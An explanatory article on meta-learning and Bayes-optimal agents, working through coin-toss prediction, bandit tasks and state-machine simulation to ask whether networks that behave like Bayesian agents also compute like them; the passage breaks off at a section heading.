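# Behavioural and computational equivalence between meta-learned agents and Bayes-optimal agents

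## What are a meta-learned agent and a Bayes-optimal agent?

Meta-learning trains a neural network on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new task of the same kind after a little experience. A Bayes-optimal agent is a statistical ideal. It starts with explicit assumptions about which tasks are likely, revises them by the rules of probability as observations come in, and makes the predictions or choices with the best expected result. The two act very much alike, even though the network learns by trial and error and the ideal agent's behaviour is calculated. Two papers from the AI company DeepMind examined this similarity. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argued on theoretical grounds that the two should act alike, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared them directly on small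 prediction and gambling tasks.

If a trained network predicts exactly as a Bayes-optimal agent would, does it also compute its predictions in the same way, and does it believe anything in doing so? Researchers can check the predictions from outside, but the steps that produce them happen inside the network. It isn't obvious that evidence about either would settle whether the network has beliefs.

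### Training on many tasks

Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new mazes. This is more useful than the route an agent learns by training in a single maze.

In a coin-tossing task, a program starts each episode (one run at one task) by drawing the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, from a probability distribution. The distribution that supplies a task's hidden parameters is called the task distribution. The network is not given the bias. It outputs a probability that the next toss will be heads, receives the result, and repeats this for 20 tosses. Each prediction incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred, so confident mistakes incur the largest losses. The program then draws a new bias for the next episode. Mikulik and colleagues trained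 their coin predictors for ten million steps, with 128 episodes in a batch.

Training gradually changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, over a huge number of coins. Within an episode, the weights stay fixed and the network's memory changes from toss to toss. The program resets this memory before each new coin. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, but the network still adapts through its memory. For example, after eight heads in ten tosses, its memory has changed and its predictions lean towards heads. A meta-learned agent is a network like this, with memory and trained over many tasks from one distribution, that adapts to a new task with its weights fixed.

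A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time, and its memory is a fixed-length list of numbers that it carries from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, can instead access all the earlier items in its input at every step. When a sequence model like these adapts to a task from the examples in its input, with its weights fixed, researchers call this in-context learning. The training can be the same as in meta-learning. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, train transformers on sequences from randomly drawn tasks, and their first example is the coin. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, train networks on simulated tasks to carry out statistical inference on new datasets, and describe the result as "a form of in-context learning". The hidden quantity can also change during an episode, unlike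 a coin's bias. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) studies tasks of this kind, using a newer relative of the recurrent network.

### A coin with an unknown bias

We assume that every value of the bias θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. This is the prior, the probability distribution over the hypotheses before any data, and statisticians write it as Beta(1,1). In general, Beta(α,β) has density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), which is flat when α and β are both 1. For a meta-learned agent, the task distribution serves as the prior.

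The coin now lands heads, tails, heads. A coin with bias θ produces that sequence with probability θ × (1−θ) × θ = θ²(1−θ). To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior by this probability and rescale so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over the hypotheses given the data. Its density is 12θ²(1−θ), which is Beta(3,2). The posterior peaks at θ = 2/3, the observed share of heads, but three tosses are weak evidence, so there is still a probability of about 0.31 that the coin favours tails.

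For the next toss, the Bayesian doesn't pick the likeliest bias and go with that. The prediction is an average over every possible bias, weighted by the posterior:

∫ θ × 12θ²(1−θ) dθ = 3/5.

So heads gets 3/5 and tails 2/5. These probabilities form the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the hypotheses' predictions for the next observation, weighting each by that hypothesis's posterior probability. With a uniform prior, the calculation needs only the counts of heads and tails. After h heads and t tails, the posterior is Beta(1+h, 1+t), and the probability of heads next is (1+h)/(2+h+t).

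| Tosses so far | Heads, tails | Posterior | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 |
| heads | 1, 0 | Beta(2,1) | 2/3 |
| heads, tails | 1, 1 | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 |
| heads, tails, heads | 2, 1 | Beta(3,2) | 3/5 |

The order of the tosses doesn't affect the final posterior. Tails, heads, heads gives (1−θ) × θ × θ, which is the same product, so the posterior and the prediction of 3/5 are the same too. The predictions along the way do differ (the probability of heads is 1/3 after an opening tail and 2/3 after an opening head), but their product doesn't, because each of the three orderings of two heads and a tail has a prior probability of 1/12. A sequence is called exchangeable when reordering it never changes its probability. Many tasks lack this property, including the Markov chains that Aswadi and colleagues also study, where the chance of each symbol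 depends on the one before. There, an agent has to keep track of how often each symbol followed each other one, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are different evidence.

For the coin, then, the counts of heads and tails contain all the information from past tosses that helps predict future ones. A summary with this property is called a sufficient statistic. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, but it includes their order, which prediction doesn't require. There are 1,048,576 possible lists of 20 tosses but only 21 possible pairs of counts. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only what prediction requires, as the pair of counts does.

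An agent needs to keep more than its current prediction, as the table shows. The probability of heads is 1/2 before any toss and 1/2 again after one head and one tail. If the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 2/3 in the first case but only to 3/5 in the second, because the posterior has already narrowed a little. An agent that kept only the 1/2 could not tell how far to update. It needs the posterior, or something that determines it, such as the counts. The posterior over the hidden task, given the history so far, is called the belief state. This is a technical term for a probability distribution, and using it leaves open whether a system that tracks such a distribution believes anything.

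The optimal prediction depends on the prior. In one task, Mikulik and colleagues draw the coin's bias from Beta(1,5), which heavily favours tails. After the same three tosses, the posterior is Beta(3,6) and the optimal prediction for heads is 1/3. A Bayes-optimal agent is therefore optimal for a particular task distribution, meaning that its predictions minimise expected loss, or its actions maximise expected return, when tasks are drawn from that distribution.

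This makes general-purpose language models harder to assess, because nobody drew their training text from a known distribution of coins. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven such models up to 100 flips and compared their predictions with the formula above. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of the error in its own coin experiments to badly calibrated priors and finds the updating itself roughly correct. A prior that favours biased coins would produce an overshoot after a few flips, but it explains less of any overshoot as the number of flips grows.

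### Predictors as state machines

The counting procedure is an example of a state machine. A state machine has an initial state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input, and a rule for the output. For the Bayesian coin predictor:

- the initial state is the pair (1,1);
- heads adds 1 to the first number, and tails adds 1 to the second;
- the output, from a state (α,β), is a probability of heads of α/(α+β).

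The sequence heads, tails, heads moves the machine from (1,1) through (2,1) and (2,2) to (3,2). Ortega and colleagues draw the whole machine as a lattice, with an arrow for heads and an arrow for tails leaving every state. Heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads, and this merging of paths is how the machine's structure captures the irrelevance of order.

A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine as well. Mikulik and colleagues write it as two functions:

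s_t = g(x_t, s_{t−1}) and y_t = f(x_t, s_{t−1}).

Here x_t is the latest input, s_{t−1} is the memory before that input, s_t is the memory after it, and y_t is the output. The weights determine both f and g. In the coin predictors, the network's state is a list of 64 numbers, while the Bayesian agent's state has two. Training rewards good outputs but doesn't specify what any of the 64 numbers should represent. The network is still the same kind of machine as the counting machine, so their internal states can be compared.

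### From predicting to choosing

In the tasks so far the agent only watches, but in a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, it also has to act. Each of the two levers, or arms, gives a reward of 1 or 0 with its own hidden probability. In the version closest to the coin task, both probabilities are drawn from Beta(1,1), and the agent pulls one arm at each of 20 steps. It aims to maximise the total reward, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step.

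Each arm is in effect a coin whose result the agent sees only when it chooses to toss it. The agent can therefore play optimally using just four counts, the successes and failures on each arm. The number of pulls left also matters, but the agent can work it out from the four counts, which add up to the pulls already made. Reinforcement learning, in which agents train on rewards, has a general version of this construction called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this process as combining the ordinary state of the environment with a belief distribution over the hidden task.

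The agent still needs a rule for choosing an arm from the four counts. Suppose one arm has given two successes and a failure, so that its posterior is Beta(3,2) and its chance of reward is 0.6, while the other is untried and has a chance of 0.5. If only one pull remains, the tried arm is better. With two pulls left, trying the new arm first lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.1. A success would raise the new arm's chance to 2/3, and after a failure the agent can go back to the old arm, so the expected reward on the final pull rises from 0.600 to 0.633. That gain is less than the 0.1 lost. But information from one pull can improve every later pull, so with enough pulls left, trying the new arm first becomes the better choice.

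The Bayes-optimal agent solves this trade-off between exploration and reward exactly, by working backwards from the last pull through every state it could reach. The Gittins index is a shortcut, which Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe as comparing each uncertain option with "an equivalent deterministic option". An arm's index is the guaranteed reward per pull that would be just as attractive as the arm, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest index. For a discount factor of 0.99, the tables in Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give an index of 0.8699 for the untried arm and 0.8268 for the Beta(3,2) arm, so the optimal agent pulls the untried arm even though it is less likely to give a reward on the next pull.

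The proof that this rule is optimal assumes an endless run of pulls, but Mikulik and colleagues use Gittins indices for episodes of 20 pulls. Their "optimal" player is therefore strictly an approximation, though probably a close one. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that a version of the rule for finite runs can also be suboptimal, but finds it almost indistinguishable in practice from the Bayesian optimal strategy for two arms and short runs.

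An agent can also track the right posterior and act on it badly. Villar and colleagues simulated clinical trials with 148 patients and two treatments, whose success rates were 0.3 and 0.5. Always choosing the treatment with the higher current chance of success cured 67.75 patients on average, and the Gittins rule cured 70.21. A form of Thompson sampling, which picks each treatment with a probability tied to the posterior probability that it is the better one, cured 64.85. These three rules all use the same four counts, the successes and failures for each treatment. Assigning patients at random cured 59.17.

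### Two claims of equivalence

When someone says that a meta-learned agent "is" Bayesian, they may mean either of two things.

Behavioural equivalence is a claim about outputs: given the same history, the network and the Bayes-optimal agent do the same. After heads, tails, heads the network also gives 3/5, and likewise for every other history. (In a bandit several choices can be equally good, so there Mikulik and colleagues compare the rewards that the agents earn.)

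A meta-learned network and a Bayesian machine are computationally equivalent if each internal state of the network maps consistently to a state of the machine, and each state of the machine to a state of the network, so that the starting states correspond, every step in one corresponds to a step in the other, and the outputs agree throughout. Computer scientists call a step-by-step match in one direction a simulation. Ortega and colleagues make a similar structural claim when they write that the network performs Bayesian updates "under the hood", with its memory tracking the sufficient statistics.

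Only the claim about outputs would be true of a network that stored every toss and recounted the heads before each prediction. Its predictions would match the Bayesian machine's, but heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads would leave it in two different states, while the Bayesian machine has one state for both.

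## Why does training on many tasks lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour?

During training, the program draws a coin, tosses it, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. None of these steps applies Bayes' rule, but Ortega and colleagues give a short proof that the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian one.

### From average loss to the posterior predictive

Let θ be the hidden parameter of a task, τ the sequence of observations in one episode, and π the network's predictions. In each training episode:

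1. The program draws θ from the task distribution P(θ).
2. It generates a sequence τ from that task, with probability P(τ|θ).
3. It adds up the losses −log π(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t stands for all the observations before x_t.

The probabilities that the network gives to successive observations multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, π(τ), so the total loss is −log π(τ). The value of θ affected which sequence came up, but it doesn't appear in the loss. Averaging over all tasks and all sequences gives

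Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) × [−log π(τ)] = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), with P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ|θ).

The hidden task has dropped out. What remains is P(τ), the mixture distribution, which is the probability of getting τ from a randomly drawn task. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of π from this mixture, meaning the average loss of predicting with π when the data come from P. It splits into two parts:

−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ) + Σ_τ P(τ) log [P(τ)/π(τ)].

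The network does not affect the first part, the entropy of the mixture. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from P. It is zero if π equals P and positive otherwise, so the mixture is the only predictor that minimises expected loss. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give this form of the proof in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

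To get the next prediction from the mixture, we divide the probability of the sequence including x_t by the probability of the sequence before it:

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t).

This is the posterior predictive distribution. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the mixture gives heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/12 and heads-tails-heads-heads a probability of 1/20. Dividing the second by the first gives 3/5, the same answer as before.

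The mixture's predictions adapt during an episode, and the extra loss from having to adapt is bounded. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely coins. The mixture's probability for any sequence is at least 1/1,000 of the probability under the true coin, because the true coin's probability, weighted by 1/1,000, is one of the terms in the sum. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knows the coin by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the episode runs.

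The result also depends on the loss. If the program scored each prediction by its absolute distance from the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the best output after heads-tails-heads would be 1, not 3/5. With squared error, the best output is the posterior mean, which is again 3/5 for the coin. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) takes the posterior mean as the target for networks that learn numerical functions from examples. For a quantity with many possible values, however, the mean alone doesn't determine the distribution.

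### Bayes-filtered data

Of a million training episodes with the uniform prior, about 83,000 begin with heads, tails, heads. Coins that strongly favour tails rarely start this way, and neither do coins that almost always land heads, so both kinds are scarce in this group. The group's coin biases follow Beta(3,2), which is the posterior, and about 50,000 of the 83,000 episodes continue with heads.

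So after this opening, the next toss is heads three times in five. An output of 3/5 gives the network an average loss of 0.673 on that toss, compared with 0.683 for the observed frequency of 2/3 and 0.693 for 1/2. Training to lower the loss therefore pushes the output towards 3/5, without anyone calculating a posterior.

Ortega and colleagues describe such data as Bayes-filtered. If the episodes are grouped by their opening observations, each task appears in a group in proportion to its prior probability times the probability that it produces that opening, as Bayes' rule requires. The network only has to fit the frequencies in each group. Ortega and colleagues say that training "amortizes" the inference, meaning that most of the computation happens in advance and the trained network needs little for each prediction. This is most useful for task distributions that are easy to sample from but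 have no workable formula for the posterior.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof shows which predictor is best, but a particular network may not learn it. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds the minimiser, and they call this "a very strong assumption".

The network must be able to produce Bayes-optimal behaviour with some setting of its weights. A network without memory can't, because it makes the same prediction for the tenth toss whatever the first nine were. With the uniform prior, the best it can do is output 1/2 every time. Genewein and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which applies however flexible the network is otherwise. Mikulik and colleagues tried networks that received only the last few observations, and these performed much worse when the window was short. Extending the window to the whole episode restored nearly all of the lost performance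 on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off.

Training must also find weights that give the optimal predictions. The expected loss has a single minimum as a function of the predictions, but as a function of the weights it can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. When Genewein and colleagues trained the same networks from ten random starting points, the best runs came close to optimal for nearly every type of network, but for some types the typical run did so less reliably.

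The data must be ample, since the program minimises an average over the episodes it has sampled, not the true expected loss. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 tosses. A large network that trained repeatedly on the same thousand sequences could get its lowest training loss by memorising them. Wakayama and Suzuki put numbers on this for a simplified transformer. They bound its average squared distance from the Bayesian prediction by a sum of three terms, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

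m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

N is the number of training sequences, each from a freshly drawn task, p is the number of examples in each sequence, and m is the number of features the network can compute. The constant α describes the smoothness of the problem, and d is the dimension of each example. More features let the network approximate the Bayesian predictor more closely, but they also take more data to fit. Longer sequences reduce only the middle term, so in this bound more data per task can't fully make up for too few tasks.

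Each episode should start from the same memory state. If the program left the memory unchanged and sometimes used the same coin in consecutive episodes, the network could start an episode with evidence about the coin, and 1/2 would no longer be the best first prediction. A fixed starting state prevents this, so the task distribution alone serves as the prior. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) makes the reset the first step of its training loop. The reset is a sufficient condition, and the argument also covers a coin that changes without warning during an episode, if the task distribution includes such changes.

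Finally, the guarantee is weaker for histories that are rare in training, because expected loss weights each error by the probability of the history where it occurs. When the bias comes from Beta(1,5), for example, nineteen heads in a row occur about once in 42,500 episodes, and the correct probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.8. A network that output 0.5 there would add less than 0.000005 to an expected loss of more than 7 per episode. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to correct the mistake, and none at all for histories with probability zero. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues claim a match only for the "most probable" sequences. They also note that behaviour on inputs longer than the training episodes depends on how the network generalises.

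Small recurrent networks can meet these conditions closely enough to predict almost optimally, while transformers show several ways of falling short.

### When the agent acts

In a bandit task, the agent's choices determine which data it gets, since an arm that it never pulls provides no evidence.

Training optimises the agent for expected return over tasks drawn from P(θ), and a policy that maximises this return is Bayes-optimal by definition. Because the agent chooses each action from the history alone, without access to θ, only the action's outcome, not the choice itself, changes the posterior over tasks. After any history that can occur, the best action is the one with the highest expected future reward under that posterior, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

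Training an agent to act is harder than training a predictor, because an untrained network doesn't yet make good choices after each action. A predictor's training data have the right distribution from the start, but an agent has to find the optimal policy while its current policy is still generating the data. In one training scheme Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates the future reward of each action. It begins by choosing at random and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, so that early on it also tries actions that look poor.

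Exploring helps an agent only if it can use what it finds, but it can't learn to use information that it never gathers. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built a bandit problem where training fails to reach the optimum. One safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5, so a good agent tries several and then stays with the best. Norman and Clune trained recurrent networks on total reward over 100 pulls, using a standard method, RL². In four of five runs, the network learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of 50.

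| Method | Average total reward over 100 pulls |
|---|---|
| RL², five runs | 56.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 |
| First-Explore | 127.7 |

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combines them only after training. A Bayes-optimal agent would by definition get at least as much reward on average as any of these methods, so RL² reached less than half of the optimum. More training didn't help, but RL² did well when the safe arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5. This suggests that the training process caused the failure, not a lack of capacity in the network. Early exploration reduced reward before the network could exploit its discoveries, so training taught it to stop exploring.

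Even perfect training on rewards may not produce a unique policy. In a two-armed bandit whose arms have the same prior, either arm is an optimal first choice, and so is any random mixture of the two. Agents that break this tie differently then collect different evidence. Under log-loss, by contrast, there is a single best prediction after every history that can occur.

### Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal action

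Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train agents without searching for an optimal policy. Each training task needs an expert that is given θ and acts optimally. The network chooses the actions, but its loss measures how well it predicts the action the expert would take. By the same argument as for coins, the best network outputs the experts' action probabilities averaged over the posterior. Sampling actions from that distribution is Thompson sampling, which is equivalent to drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

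This agent is optimal at predicting the experts' actions but not at earning rewards. In the earlier example, one arm has two successes and a failure, and the other is untried. The probability that the tried arm is better is 0.6, so Thompson sampling pulls it 60% of the time, however many pulls remain. On the last pull, this gives an expected reward of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for always choosing the tried arm. When many pulls remain, the optimal choice is always the untried arm, but Thompson sampling picks it only 40% of the time. The experts never explore because they already know which arm is better, so the network can't learn the value of information from their actions.

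The gap between Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal behaviour can be much larger when exploring takes several steps. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small grid with a goal hidden in one of several cells. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order. A Thompson-sampling agent picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already searched. With 15 steps per episode, the Bayes-optimal agent matches an agent that knows the goal from the second episode onwards, while the Thompson-sampling agent needs six episodes.

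### What the memory has to contain

The argument so far covers only the network's outputs. Ortega and colleagues also claim that its memory tracks sufficient statistics, and a weak form of this claim follows directly if its predictions are optimal.

A recurrent network's later outputs depend on the past only through its memory. If two histories leave it in the same memory state, it must make the same predictions after both, whatever observations follow. If all those predictions are optimal, the two histories must have the same implications for the rest of the episode. Histories with different implications must therefore leave the network in different states, so its memory is a sufficient statistic.

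The argument requires the agent to predict correctly throughout the episode, not just on the next toss. A memory that kept only the current prediction, as in the earlier example of the two 1/2s, would fail on the toss after next. In *computational mechanics*, a field that studies the memory needed for prediction, *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* calls states "weakly prescient" if they are sufficient for predicting the next symbol and "prescient" if they are sufficient for predicting the whole future.

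This conclusion is fairly weak. A transformer with its whole history in view satisfies it trivially, because a complete record is always sufficient. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that even untrained recurrent networks come close, since their memory tends to reach a different state after every history. Training adds a way to turn that memory into the right predictions. The conclusion is weaker still for an agent that earns rewards, because its memory has to distinguish two histories only if they require different actions, now or later. For example, before the last pull of a bandit, the agent only needs to remember which arm is better.

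The memory also need not be minimal. Loss depends only on outputs, so a network can use one state for heads-tails-heads and another for tails-heads-heads without increasing its loss, if both lead to the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues note this, and add that training runs with different random starting points can produce different state machines. However, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that, in general, the minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic. For coin tosses, this means we can always work out the counts from a sufficient memory. Such a memory can split the state for two heads and one tail into several, but it can't merge that state with the one for one head and two tails.

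Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 memory cells to predict coin tosses. An LSTM is a recurrent network with adjustable gates that control what it keeps and discards. Training used 1,000 batches of 100 episodes, each with 10 tosses. They then plotted the network's memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most. The points formed a lattice much like that of the minimal counting machine, with heads-tails and tails-heads leading to nearly the same point.

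The task was an easy test of the theory. The network predicts after zero to nine tosses, which gives 1,023 possible histories but only 55 pairs of counts. With uniformly distributed biases, even the rarest nine-toss history should have come up about 80 times in the 100,000 episodes. The plot is good evidence that the network's memory mainly reflects the counts. It can't establish that the network represents histories with equal counts identically, because a two-dimensional plot doesn't show differences in the remaining directions, and the authors judged the resemblance by eye.

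Their wording also varies in strength. They write that meta-learned agents behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, and they describe the Bayesian updates "under the hood" as implicit. The proof supports the "as if" claim, and it would also hold for a table that listed the right probability for each of the 1,023 histories. By the argument about memory, the network also keeps enough information to determine the relevant predictions, but the argument doesn't specify the format. After heads, tails, heads, a network could store just its current prediction, 0.6, and the number of tosses, 3. Those two numbers determine the counts, and hence the posterior, and the network could update them directly after each toss without representing a range of possible biases.

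## What does it mean for one agent to simulate another, and what does this add to matching behaviour?

The counting machine's state (3,2) and a memory that holds 0.6 and 3 contain the same information in different forms. To compare the states of machines like these, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science.

### A function between states

Let N and M be two state machines that accept the same inputs. Both are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the input fix the next state. M simulates N if some function φ assigns a state of M to every state of N and meets three conditions:

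- φ takes the initial state of N to the initial state of M.
- If an input moves N from s to s′, the same input moves M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- N in state s gives the same output as M in state φ(s).

Mikulik and colleagues let the output also depend on the latest input, which changes nothing essential. We can ignore any state that no sequence of inputs reaches.

Suppose N is a recorder, which stores the full list of tosses, and M is the counter. Let φ count the heads and tails in the list and add 1 to each number. Then φ maps the empty list to (1,1), the counter's initial state. Adding a toss to the list and then applying φ gives the same pair as applying φ first and then updating the counter with that toss. The two agents also make the same predictions, so the counter simulates the recorder.

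The recorder doesn't simulate the counter, because no function maps each counter state to the matching recorder state. The histories heads-tails-heads, heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads all put the counter in state (3,2), but each leaves the recorder with a different list. A function can give only one output for each input, so it can't map (3,2) to all three lists.

If M simulates N, the two machines behave identically, because they start in corresponding states, each input takes them to corresponding states, and corresponding states give the same output. It is harder to determine whether identical behaviour also guarantees a simulation.

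### Functions and relations

The term "simulation" goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces part of his unpublished 1970 memo about programs that store their data in an "unnatural" form. A theorem prover might store a logical clause as a string of symbols, because strings are quick to process, although the programmer thinks of the clause as a set of formulae. Milner looked for a function that maps the states of the real program to those of an ideal program that uses the natural form. If such a function exists and the ideal program is correct, then so is the real one. A network whose 64 numbers tracked two counts would have an unnatural representation in this sense, and the counter would be its ideal program.

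(Milner's wording runs the opposite way. In the memo the real program simulates the ideal one, whereas Mikulik and colleagues would say that the Bayesian machine simulates the network. In both cases the function goes from the messier machine to the tidier one.)

Simulation is useful for such proofs because we can check single steps instead of whole runs. For example, there are 2,097,151 histories of up to 20 tosses (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰), but the counter reaches only 231 states in that time, one for each pair of counts that adds up to 20 or less. To prove that another machine with matching states makes the same predictions, we need to check only 231 outputs and the 420 steps between states.

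The usual modern definition, set out in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007), uses a relation instead of a function to pair states, so one state can have several partners. The initial states must be paired, and paired states must have the same output. Whenever N takes a step, M must be able to take a step with the same input so that the new states are also paired. If these conditions also hold with N and M swapped, the relation is a bisimulation, an idea that David Park introduced to computer science in 1981 and Milner developed further.

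Bisimulation is most useful for systems whose next step isn't fixed. For example, suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then offers a choice of tea or coffee. A second takes a coin and then moves at random into one of two states, one offering only tea and the other only coffee. Both machines allow the sequences coin-tea and coin-coffee, but they aren't bisimilar, because the second has no state that offers both drinks.

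Deterministic machines have no such hidden branching, and Girard and Pappas give the standard result that bisimulation and equal behaviour coincide for them. To build the bisimulation, we pair the states that N and M reach after each history. The empty history pairs the initial states. If both machines then receive the same input, their next states are also paired, because they share the longer history. Paired states give the same output because the machines behave alike. For the counter and the recorder, this relation pairs (3,2) with each of the three lists of two heads and a tail.

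With the relational definition, then, a structural match between two deterministic agents would be the same as a behavioural match, so any extra content in Mikulik and colleagues' claim has to come from their use of functions. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, call the function a "refinement" and the relation a "forward simulation". They prove that a forward simulation from A to B exists whenever B is deterministic and can produce every finite sequence that A can. Their corresponding theorem for functions adds the condition that only one route leads to each state of A. The recorder meets this condition because each list comes from exactly one history, so there is a function from the recorder's states to those of any deterministic machine with the same behaviour.

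### Why behaviour already guarantees one map

The recorder is at one extreme, since it never merges two histories. The minimal machine is at the other, since it has the fewest states of any machine with a given behaviour. Every machine with that behaviour maps onto it. The proof uses a construction from the 1950s by John Myhill and Anil Nerode.

1. Call two histories equivalent if the outputs after them are the same whatever inputs follow. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are equivalent. The empty history and heads-tails are not, because the predictions differ after one more head.
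2. Build a machine with one state for each group of equivalent histories. It starts in the group that contains the empty history. An input x moves it from the group of a history u to the group of ux, meaning u followed by x. The choice of u within the group doesn't matter. If u and v have the same future outputs under all inputs, then so do ux and vx.
3. Now take any machine N with the same behaviour, and suppose that u and v lead it to the same state. From there, its outputs depend only on that state and on the inputs to come, so u and v are equivalent. Each state of N therefore corresponds to exactly one group.
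4. Let φ take each state of N to its group. The initial state goes to the group of the empty history. If u leads N to s, and x then moves it to s′, the history ux leads to s′, so φ(s′) is the group that x reaches from φ(s). The outputs agree because the two machines behave alike, so φ is a simulation.
5. Every group contains some history, and that history leads N to some state. So φ covers all the groups, and N must have at least as many states as there are groups. The grouped machine is therefore minimal.

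In *Automata and Coinduction*, Rutten proves a version of this result and shows that each machine has only one such function. Rutten's machines can have infinitely many states and inputs, but each state outputs only 0 or 1. The argument also works for more than two outputs, since it depends only on whether outputs are equal. In *Algebra-Coalgebra Duality in Brzozowski’s Minimization Algorithm*, Bonchi, Bonsangue and colleagues derive minimisation methods for Moore machines, whose states can have a wider range of outputs.

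For coin tosses, the groups are the pairs of counts. Suppose a machine in the state (α,β) predicts heads with probability p, and would predict q after another head. Then p = α/(α+β) and q = (α+1)/(α+β+1), which together give

α + β = (1 − q)/(q − p).

If p = 1/2 and q = 2/3, the total is 2 and the state is (1,1). If p = 1/2 and q = 3/5, the total is 4 and the state is (2,2). These two predictions determine both counts, so no two states give all the same future predictions. The counter is therefore the minimal machine.

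It follows that if a network predicts exactly as the Bayesian does after every history, a function from its states to the counts must exist. We would learn nothing from finding that function that we didn't already know from the outputs. The same is true of any other task and its minimal Bayesian predictor. This is less surprising given that Milner's purpose was to establish facts about behaviour. The definition also puts no limit on how complicated φ can be, and for the recorder, φ does all of the counting.

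The proof requires agreement after every history, however long, but training episodes end. After 13 heads and 6 tails, the probability of heads is 14/21, or 2/3, the same as after a single head. In an episode of 20 tosses, the prediction after these 19 tosses is the last. A network could therefore use the same state after 13 heads and 6 tails as after one head, and still make all 20 predictions perfectly. No function could then map its states to the counts, because it would have to map the shared state to both (14,7) and (2,1). Also giving the function the number of tosses so far solves this, because at any given toss each prediction corresponds to only one number of heads.

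### What a map in the other direction adds

Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. Suppose φ from N to M and ψ from M to N are simulations.

If a history leads N to state s and M to state t, then φ(s) must be t, because φ matches the initial states and every step after them. For the same reason, ψ(t) must be s. Applying φ and then ψ therefore returns every state of N to itself, and applying them in the opposite order does the same for every state of M. So φ is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves the initial state, the steps and the outputs. The two machines are therefore isomorphic, which means that their state diagrams differ only in the names of the states.

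If two machines are isomorphic, any two histories that lead to the same state in one machine also lead to the same state in the other. A network that is computationally equivalent to the counter must therefore be in the same state after heads-tails-heads, heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads. If its memory keeps any trace of the order, even one that never affects an output, a single counter state corresponds to several network states, and the map from the counter to the network fails. Computational equivalence therefore requires the network to match the counter's behaviour and also to discard all the information that the minimal Bayesian machine discards.

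It must not discard more than that. Mikulik and colleagues point out that strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network simple during training, can leave it unable to represent as many states as the Bayes-optimal agent needs. Such a network also fails the behavioural test.

The result also depends on which Bayesian machine we compare the network with. A program could store every toss and apply Bayes' rule to the whole list before each prediction. It would be doing Bayesian inference explicitly, but it wouldn't be computationally equivalent to the counter, because it keeps the order of the tosses. A network that kept the order might fail to match the counter for the same reason. So if the second map fails, the network's memory isn't minimal, but the network may still be doing Bayesian inference.

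### Four machines for the same coin

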